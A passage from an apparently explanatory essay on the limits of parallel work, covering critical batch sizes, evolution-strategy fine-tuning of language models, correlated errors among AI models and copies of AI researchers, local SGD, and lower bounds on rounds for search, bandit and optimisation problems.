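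The alternative is to divide the work so that each of 100 laboratories changes one ingredient. If scores are perfect, dividing is much better, since 100 runs then give all the slopes exactly, while 100 random trials leave an error about as large as the gradient. Noise in the scores can reverse this. If the errors are as large as the real differences between the random trials, and single-ingredient changes have the same typical size σ, the divided plan would have a noise scale of 10,000 runs, compared with 201 for the random trials. Changing everything at once loses this advantage if researchers can safely make single-ingredient changes ten times as large.

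### Progress per round

The noise scale describes averaging. To compare it with keeping the best trial, theorists usually study a round bowl, where the score depends only on the distance from the best possible point. In a space with very many dimensions, a random change is almost entirely sideways, and moving sideways in a bowl means moving up its side. Arnold's formulas give the progress from one trial as

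progress = sz − s²/2

Here s is the size of the trial on a suitable scale, z is a normally distributed random number that measures how well the trial points toward the goal, and progress is measured in units of 1/d of the remaining distance. Sideways movement reduces every trial's progress by nearly the same amount, s²/2, and trials differ only in z.

Suppose 100 trials have size 10. Each loses 50 to its sideways part, and the best has a z of about 2.51, so it makes progress of 25 − 50 = −25. Every trial is probably worse than the baseline. But the average of the best 25 trials makes progress of about +10.6. Their average z is 1.26, which contributes 12.6, and averaging divides the sideways loss by 25, to 2, because their sideways parts point in unrelated directions. Hans-Georg Beyer, who developed much of this theory, called the effect "genetic repair".

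When the researcher also chooses the best trial size for each rule, the gap grows with the number of trials.

| Trials per round | Keep the best trial | Average the best quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | about 200 |
| 10,000 | 7.4 | about 2,000 |

Averaging the good trials speeds up the search in direct proportion to the number of trials, while keeping only the best one speeds it up in proportion to the logarithm of that number. A search that runs one trial at a time and adopts each one that beats the baseline progresses by at most 0.2 per trial. Averaging achieves the same 0.2 per trial with thousands of trials at once, so in this model parallel work is as efficient as sequential work. Shallue and colleagues found the same perfect scaling with small batches.

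Arnold's formulas assume far more dimensions than trials, so the proportional gains must end at some point. Teytaud and Fournier (2008), in *Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension*, study search methods that use only comparisons between trials. For the round bowl, they find that 2d trials per round can give a rate of progress that does not depend on d, while one trial per round gives a rate proportional to 1/d.

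A simple scheme shows why 2d trials are enough. For each ingredient, researchers try one value on either side of the current guess. The better result shows which side the best value lies on, so 2d trials halve the range for every ingredient in one round. With only one pair of trials per round, this would take d rounds. In a round bowl the ingredients do not interact, so the work can be divided among d laboratories, each finding the best value of one ingredient.

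Beyond that, Teytaud and Fournier prove that the speedup is at most logarithmic. Their argument counts possible outcomes. If the method learns only which of its λ trials to keep, then on the round bowl that choice can come out in at most λ^(d+1) ways. Locating the best point to a given precision means telling N possible locations apart, and each round can only narrow them down by a factor of λ^(d+1). The search therefore needs at least about

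log N / ((d + 1) log λ)

rounds. Squaring the number of trials, say from 1,000 to a million, only halves this minimum.

Two quite different theories thus put the limit on useful parallel trials near the number of dimensions, but they differ on what happens beyond it. In the 2018 formula, extra trials only improve the estimate of the slope, so progress per round levels off. With methods that also use trials to find out how far to move, progress per round can keep rising slowly.

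Actual algorithms often fall short of these limits. *Log(lambda) Modifications for Optimal Parallelism* reports that theoretical speedups are far better than measured ones, and that simply increasing the number of trials is often an inferior way to run these methods in parallel. Hansen, Müller and Koumoutsakos (2003), in *Reducing the Time Complexity of the Derandomized Evolution Strategy*, examined one cause in CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns the shape of the landscape and adjusts its random changes to match. The original version gained little from using hundreds of processors instead of about twenty.

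The search algorithm had been discarding information, because each round it updated its model of the landscape using only the average path of the search, however many trials had contributed. Hansen and colleagues changed it to use the individual good trials as well. In many test problems, the number of rounds had grown with the square of the number of dimensions, and after the change it grew only in direct proportion. The limit of twenty processors came from how the algorithm pooled its results. A research field could have a similarly low limit if its researchers read only summaries of experiments.

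### Thirty trials and seven billion parameters

For years, results from evolution strategies in machine learning seemed to confirm that high-dimensional problems need many trials. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used these strategies to train neural networks for control tasks and games, with results comparable to reinforcement learning. According to *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), that work and its successors used 10,000 or more trials per round on networks with at most a few million parameters.

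Qiu and colleagues then used only 30 trials per round to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters (that is, to train already trained models further on a particular task). Each trial added random noise to every parameter and scored the altered model on a set of problems. The update averaged the random changes, weighting each by how far its score was above or below the round's average. In Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 10% correct to 60.5%. The best reinforcement learning method reached 32.5%, even though Qiu and colleagues had tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model and used the same settings for every evolution strategy run.

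*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes this result as breaking a long-held assumption that evolution strategies need thousands of trials. The result also looks impossible under the formula above, which gives a noise scale of about seven billion for a model with seven billion parameters.

The simplified noise scale fails here because it assumes equal curvature in every direction, and noise does harm only in directions that curve. Putting the random-trial estimate into the exact formula from the 2018 derivation gives, for perfect scores,

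B_noise = 1 + (total curvature in all directions) / (curvature along the gradient)

If the curvature is equal in all d directions, the noise scale is again d + 1. If a model has seven billion parameters but its loss curves in only 50 directions, equally in each, and the gradient lies within those directions, the noise scale is 51. The useful number of parallel trials depends on how many directions matter, which can be far fewer than the things one could change.

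Measurements by Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, support this account. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, again with 30 trials per round. They estimate that the model moved about 15,000 units of distance in irrelevant directions for every unit in a useful one, yet it kept improving.

The gain from a single update rose with the number of trials and levelled off at about 30. This does not show that the noise scale is 30, because the theory behind the noise scale holds the learning rate fixed, and noise harms small updates less than large ones. With a higher learning rate, more trials would probably have increased the gain further.

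The paradox in the title is that, for most of a run, the baseline steadily improved even though all 30 altered models scored worse than it did. The same thing happens in the round bowl when trials are large. To check that the scores of these failures still contained information, Dailey and colleagues compared scores for the same random changes at different sizes. Changes that did relatively well at a small size mostly also did relatively well at a large one.

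They also ran the search with smaller trials. These beat the baseline more often, but progress was much slower because scoring noise hid the differences between them. In their model, the best trial size balances scoring noise against curvature and grows with only the fourth root of the noise variance, so it doubles when the variance increases sixteenfold.

They then compared averaging with keeping only the best change. In each of 500 rounds, they took the best of the 30 random changes, shrank it to the size of a normal update and applied it. The model improved, but averaging did clearly better. Without the shrinking, applying the best change would usually have made the model worse.

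Suppose fifty laboratories each test a bundle of small changes to a shared recipe, and every bundle scores below the baseline. Researchers who adopt only bundles that beat the baseline would leave the recipe unchanged. By comparing the bad results with one another, they could still work out how to improve it. This would require laboratories to vary many things at once and report their failures, and someone to combine the reports. Most fields probably don't meet these conditions at present.

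Even 30 trials may be more than fine-tuning needs. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters using two trials per round, scored by the number of right answers. They did this by turning off the step that rescales each round's scores to a standard spread. With only two trials, rescaling always turns the scores into +1 and −1, so a lead of one lucky answer counts as much as a large lead. They claim only that some failures with few trials come from the implementation, not that two trials are always enough.

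Training a language model from scratch seems to be different. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds that it requires large numbers of trials per round, and develops a method that allows orders of magnitude more than the hundred or so used in comparable work. This may be because a trained model already does most things well, so few directions matter for a new task, while an untrained one has nearly everything to learn. But Dailey and colleagues trained a small image classifier from scratch with 16 trials per round, so starting from scratch can't be the whole explanation.

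### Are copies extra samples or extra hands?

People who disagree about the value of many AI researchers sometimes assume different rules for combining their work. One such disagreement took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post about *Rebooting the Singularity*. This paper, which Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought co-wrote, defends the idea that AI systems able to do AI research could set off a period of rapid progress. By default, it assumes that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

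A commenter objected that doubling a chatbot's thinking time does not double the quality of its answers, and that equal gains in accuracy take exponentially more compute. A second copy of an AI system is a clone, without the new ideas and training that each human hire brings. The commenter asked whether five instances of ChatGPT would produce research ideas five times as good.

If the five instances each propose an idea for the same project and someone picks the best, its expected quality under a normal model is 1.16 standard deviations above average. With ten instances, it would be 1.54. The objection is right for this kind of work, however capable each instance is.

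Davidson's co-author replied that copies of a researcher would work on different tasks in parallel, rather than try to improve the accuracy of one answer. This is the case of dividing up tasks, where returns are linear. The co-author then imagined duplicating Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. Her copies would start with the same ideas and training as her, but they could retrain and develop their own ideas. Hiring more humans, by contrast, draws on a fixed pool of talent, so later hires tend to be worse.

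The Ava argument is persuasive that copies would be as good as additional human engineers, but it gives less evidence of how much either would add. A laboratory could value a thousand copies of Ava and a thousand new hires equally because it had run out of separate tasks and neither would help much. The linear assumption also requires research to keep supplying tasks that people can do at the same time and whose results fit together.

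The commenter accepted that a couple of copies of Ava would raise output roughly linearly, but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all of Ava's blind spots. This objection applies even if there are plenty of tasks to divide up. It also weakens the case for averaging results, which cannot remove an error that every copy makes, and for keeping the best one, since copies that think alike produce fewer distinct ideas to choose from.

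## Shared errors and infrequent pooling of results

Copies that share blind spots violate the formula's condition that errors are independent. Research groups also violate the condition that everyone updates together, since they often work alone for months and pool their findings through papers. Relaxing either condition can greatly change the number of useful parallel experiments.

### Averaging errors that overlap

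Averaging B independent samples divides the variance by B. *Optimal Distributed Online Prediction Using Mini-Batches* (Dekel, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, 2010) shows the step that requires independence. The squared error of the average is the sum, over all pairs of samples, of the product of their errors, divided by B². For two different samples, this product averages to zero if their errors are independent.

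Suppose instead that any two samples' errors have a correlation of ρ, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Each of the B(B − 1) pairs of different samples now contributes ρσ², while each sample paired with itself still contributes σ², and the total becomes

variance of the average = σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B)

A larger batch shrinks only the second part. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studies votes among repeated answers from a language model, expresses the same result as an effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would be equally informative:

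effective sample size = B / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent samples can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two samples. With a correlation of 0.01, a thousand samples carry as much information as 91 independent ones, and a million carry as much as just under 100.

To see what this does to training, replace the noise term B_noise/B in the 2018 formula with B_noise × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B). This assumes that the shared part of the error has the same mix of directions as the rest. The number of steps is then

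S = S_min (1 + ρB_noise + (1 − ρ)B_noise/B)

With a noise scale of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.01, this is S_min × (11 + 990/B). The minimum number of steps is eleven times as high as before. The critical batch size, where a run takes twice its minimum, falls from 1,000 to 990/11, or 90. For the hypothetical run that needed at least 10,000 steps, the figures are:

| Batch size | Steps with independent errors | Steps with a correlation of 0.01 |
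|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 100 | 110,000 | 209,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 119,900 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110,990 |

The 1% correlation hardly matters at a batch size of 10, but at 1,000 it makes the run six times as long. Such a small correlation can have this effect because individual samples are so noisy. At a noise scale of 1,000, a single sample's error is typically 32 times as long as the true gradient. The shared part is a tenth of the error's length (the square root of 0.01), or about three times the length of the gradient, and averaging within a batch can't remove it.

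Shared errors multiply the minimum number of steps by 1 + ρB_noise, so they start to matter when ρ approaches 1/B_noise. The laboratories adjusting the share of code in their training data had a noise scale of only 25 runs, so a correlation of 0.01 would raise their minimum number of rounds by a quarter, from 10 to 12.5.

### Errors that persist from round to round

The run in the table reaches its goal despite shared errors because the calculation assumes that each step draws a new shared error, and training can average these out over many small steps. If the error is the same at every step, small steps don't help, and training moves steadily toward the wrong point.

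In the laboratories' example, adding x percentage points of code raises the score by 0.1x − 0.005x², which peaks at ten points with a gain of 0.5. Suppose every laboratory uses the same test, which has too many programming questions and so exaggerates the gain by 0.05 for each point of code. The laboratories would then settle on fifteen points, where the true gain is 0.375. If the test exaggerated the gain by 0.1 per point, they would settle on twenty points and gain nothing. Adding more laboratories would make them more confident in the wrong figure without correcting it.

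Votes among copies of a language model can fail in the same way. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) explains that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote of 11 samples is right 25% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 samples is right about 2% of the time.

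### How often AI models make the same mistake

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding any number of similar models could not raise this above about 2.6.

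On 51 of the pairs, all nine models were wrong. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Using models from different companies made little difference, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of models from the same company. Ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent voters, although the comparison favours them because the human majority defined the right answer.

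The correlation varies a lot with the choice of models. On RewardBench, a test of judging which of two answers is better, Kohli's panel had an average correlation of 0.44. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 0.21 for a different panel of ten judges on the same benchmark, so its judges are worth 3.5 independent votes instead of about 2.

Copies of a single model also repeat one another's mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per question from open models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on or off. On a set of hard science questions with four options, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On competition mathematics, where an answer could be any number, the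 figures were 14% and 26%. Across all the tests, however, reasoning cut the share of problems on which most of the eight answers were wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

More capable models don't seem to be more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option misleads many models at once. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how much agreement each question produces among other models and subtracted it. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, the remaining agreement averaged 0.17 for the pairs of models whose writing was most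 alike and 0.09 for those whose writing differed most. Choosing models that write differently might therefore help a little. But shared errors caused by tempting questions harm an average as much as those caused by similar models, so the corrected figures understate the problem for anyone pooling answers.

These studies measure errors of judgement, but experiments also have random noise that copies of a model don't share. If a thousand copies each train a small network from a different random start, the effect of the start varies from run to run. The copies are more likely to share errors in choosing what to test, writing the code and interpreting the result. If a correlation of 0.39 applied to the whole error in the laboratories' example, the minimum number of rounds would rise from 10 to about 108. One run per round would still take 260 rounds, so unlimited parallel runs would be only 2.4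 times as fast. That is probably too pessimistic for experiments with a lot of independent noise.

Shared errors also matter less when researchers can check the answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so anyone who could recognise a correct answer would have done far better by checking every model's answer than by taking the majority vote.

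### Working apart between rounds

In the 2018 formula, every sample in a batch measures the slope at the same parameters. A research group more often starts from the published state of its field, makes several changes, each building on the last, and reports the result months later.

Engineers sometimes train networks like this to reduce communication between machines. In local SGD, M machines start from the same parameters and each takes K steps on its own samples. They then average their parameters and start the next round from the average. After R rounds, each machine has taken K × R steps, but the machines have pooled their results only R times. If they instead computed all M × K gradients at the same parameters, they would take only one step per round, but with a much more accurate gradient estimate.

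*Is Local SGD Better than Minibatch SGD?* (Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the loss is exactly quadratic, the guaranteed result depends only on the total number of steps per machine, K × R. Averaging once at the very end is then as good as averaging after every step. The slope of a quadratic changes in proportion to distance, so the average of the slopes at the machines' separate positions equals the slope at their average position. The average position therefore moves as if the machines had been pooling all along.

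This breaks down when the curvature varies. Woodworth and colleagues give the example of a valley that is steeper on one side than the other. Suppose the loss is x² to the left of the lowest point and 2x² to the right, each gradient has an error of +1 or −1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Machines that start at the lowest point split evenly between 0.1 and −0.1 on the first step. On the second step, the steep side pushes its machines back by 0.04 and the gentle side by only 0.02, so the average position drifts to −0.01. Adding machines doesn't help, because they are all subject to the same drift. If enough machines had pooled their results after every step, they would have stayed at the lowest point.

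### How often to pool

Never pooling results makes learning less efficient, even in easy landscapes. Dekel and colleagues compare k machines working in isolation with one ideal machine that is k times as fast. They measure the total extra loss that builds up during learning. The guaranteed upper limit on this loss is about √k times as high for the isolated machines, or about ten times as high when there are a hundred of them.

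Delays in communication are a smaller problem. Dekel and colleagues propose a method in which machines keep working while messages travel between them, but discard the gradients computed in the meantime. In one of their examples, a short run of 15,000 samples, each batch uses 25 samples and another 100 are discarded. On longer runs the batches can grow while the delay stays the same, so the fraction discarded becomes negligible.

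*Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) derives how long machines can go without pooling results and still share the work perfectly. For smooth landscapes with a single valley, M machines taking T steps each can go about √(T/M) steps between rounds of pooling, ignoring constant factors. A hundred machines taking a million steps each can pool every hundred steps, for a total of 10,000 rounds. A thousand machines sharing the same total work take only 100,000 steps each but must pool every ten steps, so they also need 10,000 rounds.

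The number of rounds in Stich's guarantee is roughly the square root of the total number of samples, or about 10,000 rounds for the 100 million samples here, however many machines share them. This means that 10,000 machines have to pool their results after every step, and with more machines than that, the guarantee of a perfect speedup no longer applies. As with the critical batch size, adding workers shortens each round but does not reduce the number of rounds.

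With fewer rounds than this, the best arrangement depends on how much a machine can do between them. Woodworth and colleagues compared the worst-case errors of local SGD and the shared baseline for single-valley landscapes that need not be quadratic. With 10 rounds of 1,000 steps each, and so many machines that noise hardly matters, the formulas give an error of 0.1 for the shared baseline and at most 0.02 for local SGD, leaving out constants. With 1,000 rounds of 10 steps each, the errors are 0.001 for the shared baseline and between 0.002 and 0.005 for local SGD. Independent progress is therefore more valuable than a precise bearing when rounds are long and rare, but less valuable when they are short and frequent.

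A later result is less encouraging for parallel work. Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues (2021), in *The Min-Max Complexity of Distributed Stochastic Convex Optimization with Intermittent Communication*, prove that in the worst case no method can do much better than the better of two simple ones. The first pools everything into one large batch per round, and the second runs all the steps on a single machine and ignores the other M − 1. With constants set to 1, the single machine does better when the number of steps per round exceeds the cube of the number of rounds. If a field had ten rounds and each group could do more than a thousand successive experiments per round, extra groups would add almost nothing to the worst-case guarantee. This limit is for the hardest functions the theory allows. It does not hold for quadratic functions, and may not hold for others whose curvature changes slowly.

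### Results that arrive late

Asynchronous training has no rounds. Each machine reads the current parameters, computes a gradient and applies it as soon as it is ready. If other machines have updated the parameters in the meantime, the gradient is stale, and its delay is the number of those updates. Research papers have a similar problem, since they often report improvements to a baseline that the field has already replaced.

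Stale gradients make training overshoot, because each machine corrects an error that others have already corrected. With one parameter, a curvature of 1 and exact gradients, training is stable at any learning rate below 2 if the gradients are current. If every gradient is ten updates old, a learning rate above about 0.15 makes the parameter swing more and more widely.

Whether delay matters depends on the noise. *Critical Parameters for Scalable Distributed Learning with Large Batches and Asynchronous Updates* proves that one critical value, which depends mainly on the ratio of noise to signal, limits both batch size and delay. When machines combine batches with delays, the product of the two must stay below that value. With a noise scale of 1,000 and a curvature of 1, the 2018 formula gives a best learning rate of about 0.05 for a batch of 50. The noise already keeps steps so short that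 gradients ten updates old are still nearly right. For a batch of 1,000, the best rate is 0.5, and a ten-update delay would force engineers to cut it by more than two thirds.

For research, this suggests measuring publication delay in baseline updates instead of months. A six-month delay is short in a field that changes its methods every few years, but it spans 26 updates in a field that updates its standard recipe every week. If each update is based on 40 experiments, the delay covers 1,040 experiments, which is beyond the limit for a noise scale of 1,000. Faster publication would then help more than additional experiments.

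### Why findings are harder to pool than parameters

Research findings often can't be averaged the way two machines' parameters always can. If two groups build language models around incompatible designs, no model lies halfway between them. Even when a midpoint exists, it may be worse than either end. For example, if a landscape has valleys at x = −1 and x = 1 and two groups have reached the bottom of different valleys, their average is x = 0, on the ridge between them. The guarantees above assume a single valley.

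Groups that work on different parts of a problem should add up their changes rather than average them, provided that the changes don't interfere with one another. In *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning*, Patel, Glasgow and colleagues (2024) describe two machines, each of which can improve only one of two parameters. Even if each machine solves its own part perfectly, averaging covers only half of the remaining distance per round, because the other machine left that parameter unchanged. Doubling the averaged change solves the problem in one round. With fifty groups working on fifty separate parts, averaging would cover only 2% of the remaining distance per round, while adding up the changes would finish the job.

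Researchers usually pool in this second way when they merge improvements to a shared program. They can also average measurements, such as estimates of a drug's effect. But a field often keeps only the best result, adopting one group's whole approach and dropping the others. The steps the other groups took are then lost, apart from what others learn from their papers. So the theory supports some general expectations about research, such as that long separations do more harm when groups drift toward different baselines, but its formulas for the best interval between rounds don't carry over.

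The two relaxed conditions are also hard to satisfy together. Groups that read one another's work every week avoid stale results, but they are more likely to pick up the same mistaken assumptions. A hundred groups whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about nine independent groups, so ten groups that have never influenced one another would do slightly better. Copies of one AI model can avoid most of the delay by exchanging results within seconds, but they start out with the same training and many of the same errors. The ceiling of 1/ρ is therefore likely to limit them sooner than slow communication does.

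## How many successive rounds a problem needs

Even a field whose researchers make independent errors and pool their results instantly may need many rounds. In training, curvature sets the minimum number of steps, because the slope changes as the parameters move. In research, the minimum comes mostly from questions that nobody can ask until earlier ones are answered. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied this limit by counting the rounds a problem needs when each round allows many questions at once, often assuming that every answer is exact.

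### Finding one change in a million

Suppose a program has gone through a million small changes, one of which introduced a bug. Every version before that change works, every later version is broken, and a programmer can test any version. Testing the middle version halves the number of suspect changes, so a programmer who runs one test per round finds the bug in 20 rounds. With nine tests per round, the programmer can split the changes into ten equal parts and see which part contains the bug, which takes six rounds.

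| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

The formula comes from Snir (1985), in *On Parallel Searching*. With n versions to search and p tests per round,

rounds = log(n + 1) / log(p + 1)

rounded up. Here n is 999,999, because the programmer already knows that the latest version is broken. No method can guarantee fewer rounds. The tests split the suspects into at most p + 1 groups, and the bug may be in the largest.

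The tests in this example have no noise to average out, but running several per round still helps because it prepares for several possible answers at once. The benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so going from 9 tests per round to 999 makes the search three times as fast.

The bug search also has two critical batch sizes, where the 2018 formula has one. In that formula, a single batch size gives both twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum samples. In the search, running about five tests per round already uses twice the minimum total number of tests, but finishing in twice the minimum number of rounds takes 999 tests per round.

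The formula assumes that everyone learns the results of each round immediately. If each person can tell only one other person at a time, the results take about ten steps to reach all 999 testers. Two rounds of testing then require about 20 steps of communication, while a lone tester would have needed only 20 tests. Snir proves that under this restriction, searching in parallel is practically no faster.

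A search is much easier to share when the items have no order. Suppose one file in a million contains a mistake, and the other files give no hint of where it is. *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (Brânzei, Paparas and Recker, 2020) shows that searching in one round takes a million checks, searching in two rounds takes 750,000 on average, and checking one file at a time takes 500,000 on average. A thousand people would therefore finish about a thousand times as fast as one. In the bug search, the order of the versions greatly reduces the number of checks but makes the work hard to divide.

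The bug search is a chain of 20 yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. For such chains, *Sharp Two-Round Adaptivity and Round Hierarchies for Semantic Regular Expressions* (2026) proves that a round of B questions can advance by at most log₂(B + 1) steps, rounded up. To be sure of advancing three steps in one round, a researcher has to ask the first question, both possible second questions and all four possible third ones, seven in total. Ten steps take 1,023 questions. If every question had ten possible answers, three steps would take 111 questions, and each further step would multiply the total by about ten.

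### Choosing among known options

Other problems need very few rounds. In a clinical trial with two treatments, doctors who saw each patient's result before treating the next could gradually shift patients to the better treatment. In practice they treat patients in groups, and Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, worked out how much this costs. (A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options with noisy payoffs.) They measure the cost as regret, the total benefit lost compared with giving every patient the better treatment. With T patients in M groups, their method keeps the worst-case regret to about

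T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

For a million patients, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Groups | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| One patient at a time | 1,000 |

With three groups, the doctors give each treatment to half of the first 2,700 patients. If one treatment is clearly worse, they drop it. Otherwise they continue the comparison until they have treated about 139,000 patients, then give everyone else whichever treatment is ahead. This works because a large difference between treatments shows up in the small first group, and a small difference does little harm while it goes unnoticed.

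*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to any number of options. The number of groups needed to come close to the best possible regret grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of T, the number of patients. With base-2 logarithms, this is 4.3 for a million patients and 5.3 for a trillion. Letting the doctors choose the size of each group after seeing earlier results hardly helps. The theorems assume that the options stay the same and that the noise is independent and well behaved. When the options differ by a known minimum amount, much lower regret is possible, but it takes more groups, roughly log T.

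Later work suggests this pattern is fairly general. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) finds the same log log T growth when there are many related options, and *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) finds it when the shape of the payoffs is largely unknown.

Of these theorems, the one that best matches a team of researchers concerns K agents looking for the best option together. In *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* (Tao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019), each agent chooses its own tests during a round, using its own results as they arrive, and shares everything at the end of the round. With a fixed amount of time and R rounds, the agents can work about K^((R−1)/R) times as fast as one agent, ignoring logarithmic factors. A hundred agents get no speedup from one round, since each has to find the answer alone. They work about 10 times as fast with two rounds,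 22 times with three and 32 times with four. Getting nearly the full K-fold speedup takes about ln K rounds, which is roughly five for a hundred agents and seven for a thousand.

### Problems that reveal one thing per round

Finding the lowest point of a landscape with many dimensions can take many rounds, no matter how many places the searchers examine in each. *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies convex functions, whose landscapes have a single valley. The paper limits the steepness to 1 and the search to a ball of radius 1, but allows the slope to change abruptly, as at a fold. Each query gives the exact height and slope at one point.

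Gradient descent with one query per round gets within ε of the lowest height in about 1/ε² rounds. Bubeck and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if 1/ε² is less than roughly √d, where d is the number of dimensions. This holds even if the number of queries per round grows as any fixed power of d. Getting within 0.1 of the lowest height therefore takes on the order of 100 rounds when there are far more than 10,000 dimensions.

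The proof uses a landscape built from a sequence of hidden random directions, all perpendicular to one another. The slope at any point reveals only one of them, and this is at most the next undiscovered direction unless the point already lines up with a later one. In high dimensions, a guess is extremely unlikely to do so by chance. In a million dimensions, a random guess of length 1 typically extends about a thousandth of a unit along any given direction. The best of a million guesses extends about five thousandths, and the best of a trillion only about seven thousandths, so each round reveals at most one new direction even when it includes many guesses.

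Arkadi Nemirovski began this line of work in 1994 with functions on a box instead of a ball. As Nie, Shyam and Bullins (2026) describe it in *Bias-Reduced and Parallel Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Convex Optimization in ℓp Geometries*, Nemirovski's bound on the number of rounds is proportional to

(d / ln(2Kd))^(1/3) × ln(1/ε)

where K is the number of queries per round. In a million dimensions, going from one query per round to a million lowers this bound by only a fifth. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, proved a similar limit for the ball, which holds up to about d^(1/3) rounds, and the 2019 result extended it to about √d.

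Parallel queries do reduce the number of rounds when the target error is smaller. Bubeck and colleagues give a method that takes about d^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds for d dimensions and a target error of ε, which *Closing the Computational-Query Depth Gap in Parallel Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) describes as the best known. This is roughly 2,000 rounds for 10,000 dimensions and a target error of 0.001, compared with about 69,000 for the best method that makes one query per round. But the parallel method uses around 20 trillion queries in total.

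The same type of function can behave in both ways, depending on the number of dimensions. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) counts the rounds needed to find a nearly flat place on functions that may have several shallow valleys. In one dimension, the search works much like the bug hunt. Ignoring constant factors, ten times the precision takes about seven more rounds with one query per round, or about one more round with 99. With enough dimensions, ten times the precision takes 10,000 times as many rounds, even with polynomially many queries per round.

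The number of rounds needed for random sampling varies just as much. In the 2023 debate about whether the contributions of parallel researchers add up, one reader compared researchers to random walkers who each need some minimum time. *Sharp Lower Bounds for Parallel Log-Concave Sampling* (2026) shows that, for smooth probability distributions with a single peak, the minimum number of rounds grows only as the logarithm of the dimension d, even with polynomially many queries per round. *Lower Bounds for Parallel Diffusion Sampling* (Kou and Wang, 2026) studies the kind of sampling used in image generators, which removes some noise at each step. It proves a minimum of about d^(1/3) rounds for some mixtures of bell-shaped distributions, and a minimum proportional to d for uniform sampling from certain boxes.

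### Noise and structure together

Most of these results leave out either noise or long chains of questions, but research has both. The 2021 work by Woodworth and colleagues includes a formula with a term for each. For smooth convex functions, a good method with B samples in each of R rounds has an error of at most about

H D² / R² + σ D / √(BR)

where H is the greatest curvature, D is the distance from the starting point to the lowest point and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. More samples reduce only the second term. The two terms are equal when

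B = σ² R³ / (H² D²)

Well beyond this batch size, extra samples barely reduce the error. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of useful parallel samples, while doubling the curvature divides it by four. A project with time for 20 rounds instead of 10 can use eight times as many samples per round.

Reinforcement learning gives a similar formula for problems with H stages, where each choice affects the situation at the next stage. (H no longer means curvature.) If an agent has A choices at each stage and takes T steps in total, *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) shows that learning nearly as well as possible takes a number of batches at least proportional to

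H / log_A T + log log T

The first term is the length of the chain divided by how many stages ahead the data can reach, and the second is the small number of rounds that a bandit problem needs. With ten choices, a million steps and 60 stages, the first term is 10 and the second about 4. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a lower bound with explicit constants. In one class of problems with 102 stages and 1,000 features describing each situation, a learner that collects 9,000 samples per round needs at least 26 rounds to be reliable. Collecting a thousand times as many samples per round lowers this minimum only to 17.

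### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

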